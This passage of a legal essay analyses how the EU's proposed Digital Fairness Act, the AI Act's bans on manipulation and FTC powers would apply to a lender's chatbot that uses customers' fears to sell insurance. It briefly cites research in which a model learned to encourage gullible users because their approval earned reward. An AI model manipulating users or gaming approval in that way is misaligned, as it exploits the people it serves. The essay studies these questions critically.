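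The law professor Christoph Busch, who co-wrote the CERRE paper, is largely positive about the DFA in *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues. He calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years. His first impression is that it fits well with existing law, because it covers matters such as AI shopping agents that other EU laws leave out. CCIA Europe, by contrast, sees duplication. Peters lists the Digital Services Act, data protection law and the Consumer Rights Directive among the laws that already cover some of the same practices, and warns that several authorities could supervise the same conduct. The retail associations Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe asked legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law and to avoid new burdens on honest businesses.

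Both sides can cite the record of existing law. Domínguez de Olazábal acknowledges that the law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says this has not stopped such designs from spreading, because authorities must prove unfairness through complicated assessments. That supports both clearer prohibitions and more enforcement. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

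The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. In cases the Commission handles itself, fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulative systems, and its wording allows for a single victim. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts how "a person or a group of persons" behaves, or is meant to, by making them appreciably less able to decide on an informed basis. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

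Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It too can apply to one person. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique.

In February 2025, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act's prohibited practices. One example of manipulation is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual, where this leads to significant harm. A message can therefore fall under the ban because of how the system tailored it to one person, which is the feature of Anna's conversation that the average-consumer test handles least well.

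Under the guidelines, a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation and the system picked it up from its training data or because it earned a higher reward in training. The AI Act's recitals similarly state that the company need not have intended significant harm. The ban could therefore cover a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage gullible users because those users approved.

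The AI Act's phrase about materially distorting behaviour seems better read as borrowing the UCPD's idea of a distorted decision without its average consumer. The phrase closely follows the UCPD, and the guidelines use consumer law to help interpret it, so a company could argue that the average-consumer standard applies too. But Article 5 refers to the behaviour of a person or group and never mentions an average one. The Act's recitals also describe the prohibitions as complementing the UCPD, and the prohibitions would add little if a court still had to find that the average consumer would have been misled.

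The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban to the insurance. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the person is. Suppose Anna's policy costs 15 euros a month for three years, or 540 euros. That is unpleasant if she didn't want the policy, but she got some cover in return and could probably cancel. A court would be unlikely to call it significant harm unless she was already struggling to pay her rent.

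Article 5(1)(a) also mentions significant harm to a group of persons. If the chatbot persuaded 4,000 customers to buy the same policy, they would pay a total of 2.16 million euros. A consumer organisation could argue that the group had suffered significant harm even though no member had. The argument is uncertain, because some customers may be glad of the cover and it is unclear whether the law allows small losses to be added together. Article 5(1)(b) mentions only harm to a person, so it offers less support for adding up losses.

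The customers' situations also fit Article 5(1)(b) poorly. The guidelines generally expect a fairly stable social or economic situation, though they accept that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count. They exclude feelings that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, and leave those to Article 5(1)(a). Anna is worried but employed, Ben is trusting, and Carla is in a hurry. People in severe financial difficulty would fit well, and the guidelines give the example of a system that targets them with advertisements for predatory financial products.

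The lender would also argue that it used no manipulative technique. Under the recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Whether the chatbot's messages complied may depend on the UCPD, so a court could still have to apply the average-consumer standard.

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer organisations can also bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act. A demanding harm threshold is understandable with penalties this high, but it means the Act is designed for more serious cases than an unwanted insurance policy.

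### American law and what people expect of AI

The reasonable-consumer standard has also come up in a US dispute over state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to publish a policy statement on how its ban on deception applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. The version the FTC proposed in 2026 includes a claim about what reasonable consumers expect of model outputs.

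The argument depends on such a claim, because an altered output can deceive only people who expected an unaltered one. Expectations surely vary with the product. Someone who asks a general chatbot about the risk of redundancy may expect its best answer, while someone who talks to a lender's chatbot may expect some selling. An official statement that attributes one expectation to everybody has the same weakness as other standards based on a typical person. Copy tests or surveys would be a better basis for the claim.

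Using a policy statement in this way is also open to a legal objection, because the FTC Act has no clause that expressly overrides state consumer law, and a policy statement, whether proposed or final, does not bind the courts. An expectation of truthful outputs would not help Anna much either, because everything the chatbot told her was true.

The FTC's power over unfair practices is more promising. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone. In a 1980 statement, the FTC said that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The agency could therefore add up the losses of thousands of insurance buyers more easily than a court could under the AI Act.

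The lender would reply that its customers could have declined. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it usually leaves consumers to avoid bad purchases themselves, but acts when a seller takes advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making. It gave the example of undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill people offered fraudulent cures. Using software to detect a customer's fear and exploit it to make a sale might also qualify. But the FTC would have to show that these customers couldn't reasonably avoid the purchase, and "reasonably" again invites a comparison with other people. The lender would also have to be within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks.

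### What would bring the lender within each rule

Article 10 of the DFA, a duty of loyalty and the FTC's unfairness power could each plausibly cover the chatbot as it is. Article 10 is not yet law, and it is uncertain whether it would apply to conversations. Sellers have no general duty of loyalty. The other rules would probably apply only if the lender behaved worse, as in these examples.

| Rule | Conduct that would probably break it |
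|---|---|
| DFA blacklist | The chatbot keeps asking Carla to reconsider after she declines the insurance |
| DFA, Article 12 | The lender profiles Anna using an illness she mentioned and targets insurance advertisements at her |
| DFA, Article 13 | Anna says she has lost her job and can't pay her debts, and the lender's profiling raises her premium |
| DFA, Article 26 | A shopping assistant buys Ben a phone without disclosing the seller's commission |
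| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The chatbot frightens Anna with invented redundancies into putting her savings into a worthless investment |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The lender's AI finds people in severe debt and steers them into loans that ruin them |

The simplest way to cover Anna's case might be a new entry on the DFA's blacklist. The Commission could prohibit interfaces that choose a sales message using a misfortune or fear the trader has inferred about the customer. A court would then only need to determine whether the chatbot used such an inference to choose its message, and the lender could comply by keeping these inferences away from the software that chooses the opening.

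Such an entry would need careful wording, because a borrower who asks what happens to the loan if she loses her job should still get an answer, and that answer may well mention insurance. The entry would also leave Ben and Carla unprotected, because trusting advice and being in a hurry are not misfortunes. Extending it to every trait that makes a sale more likely would protect them, but would also stop a bookshop from recommending crime novels to people who like them.
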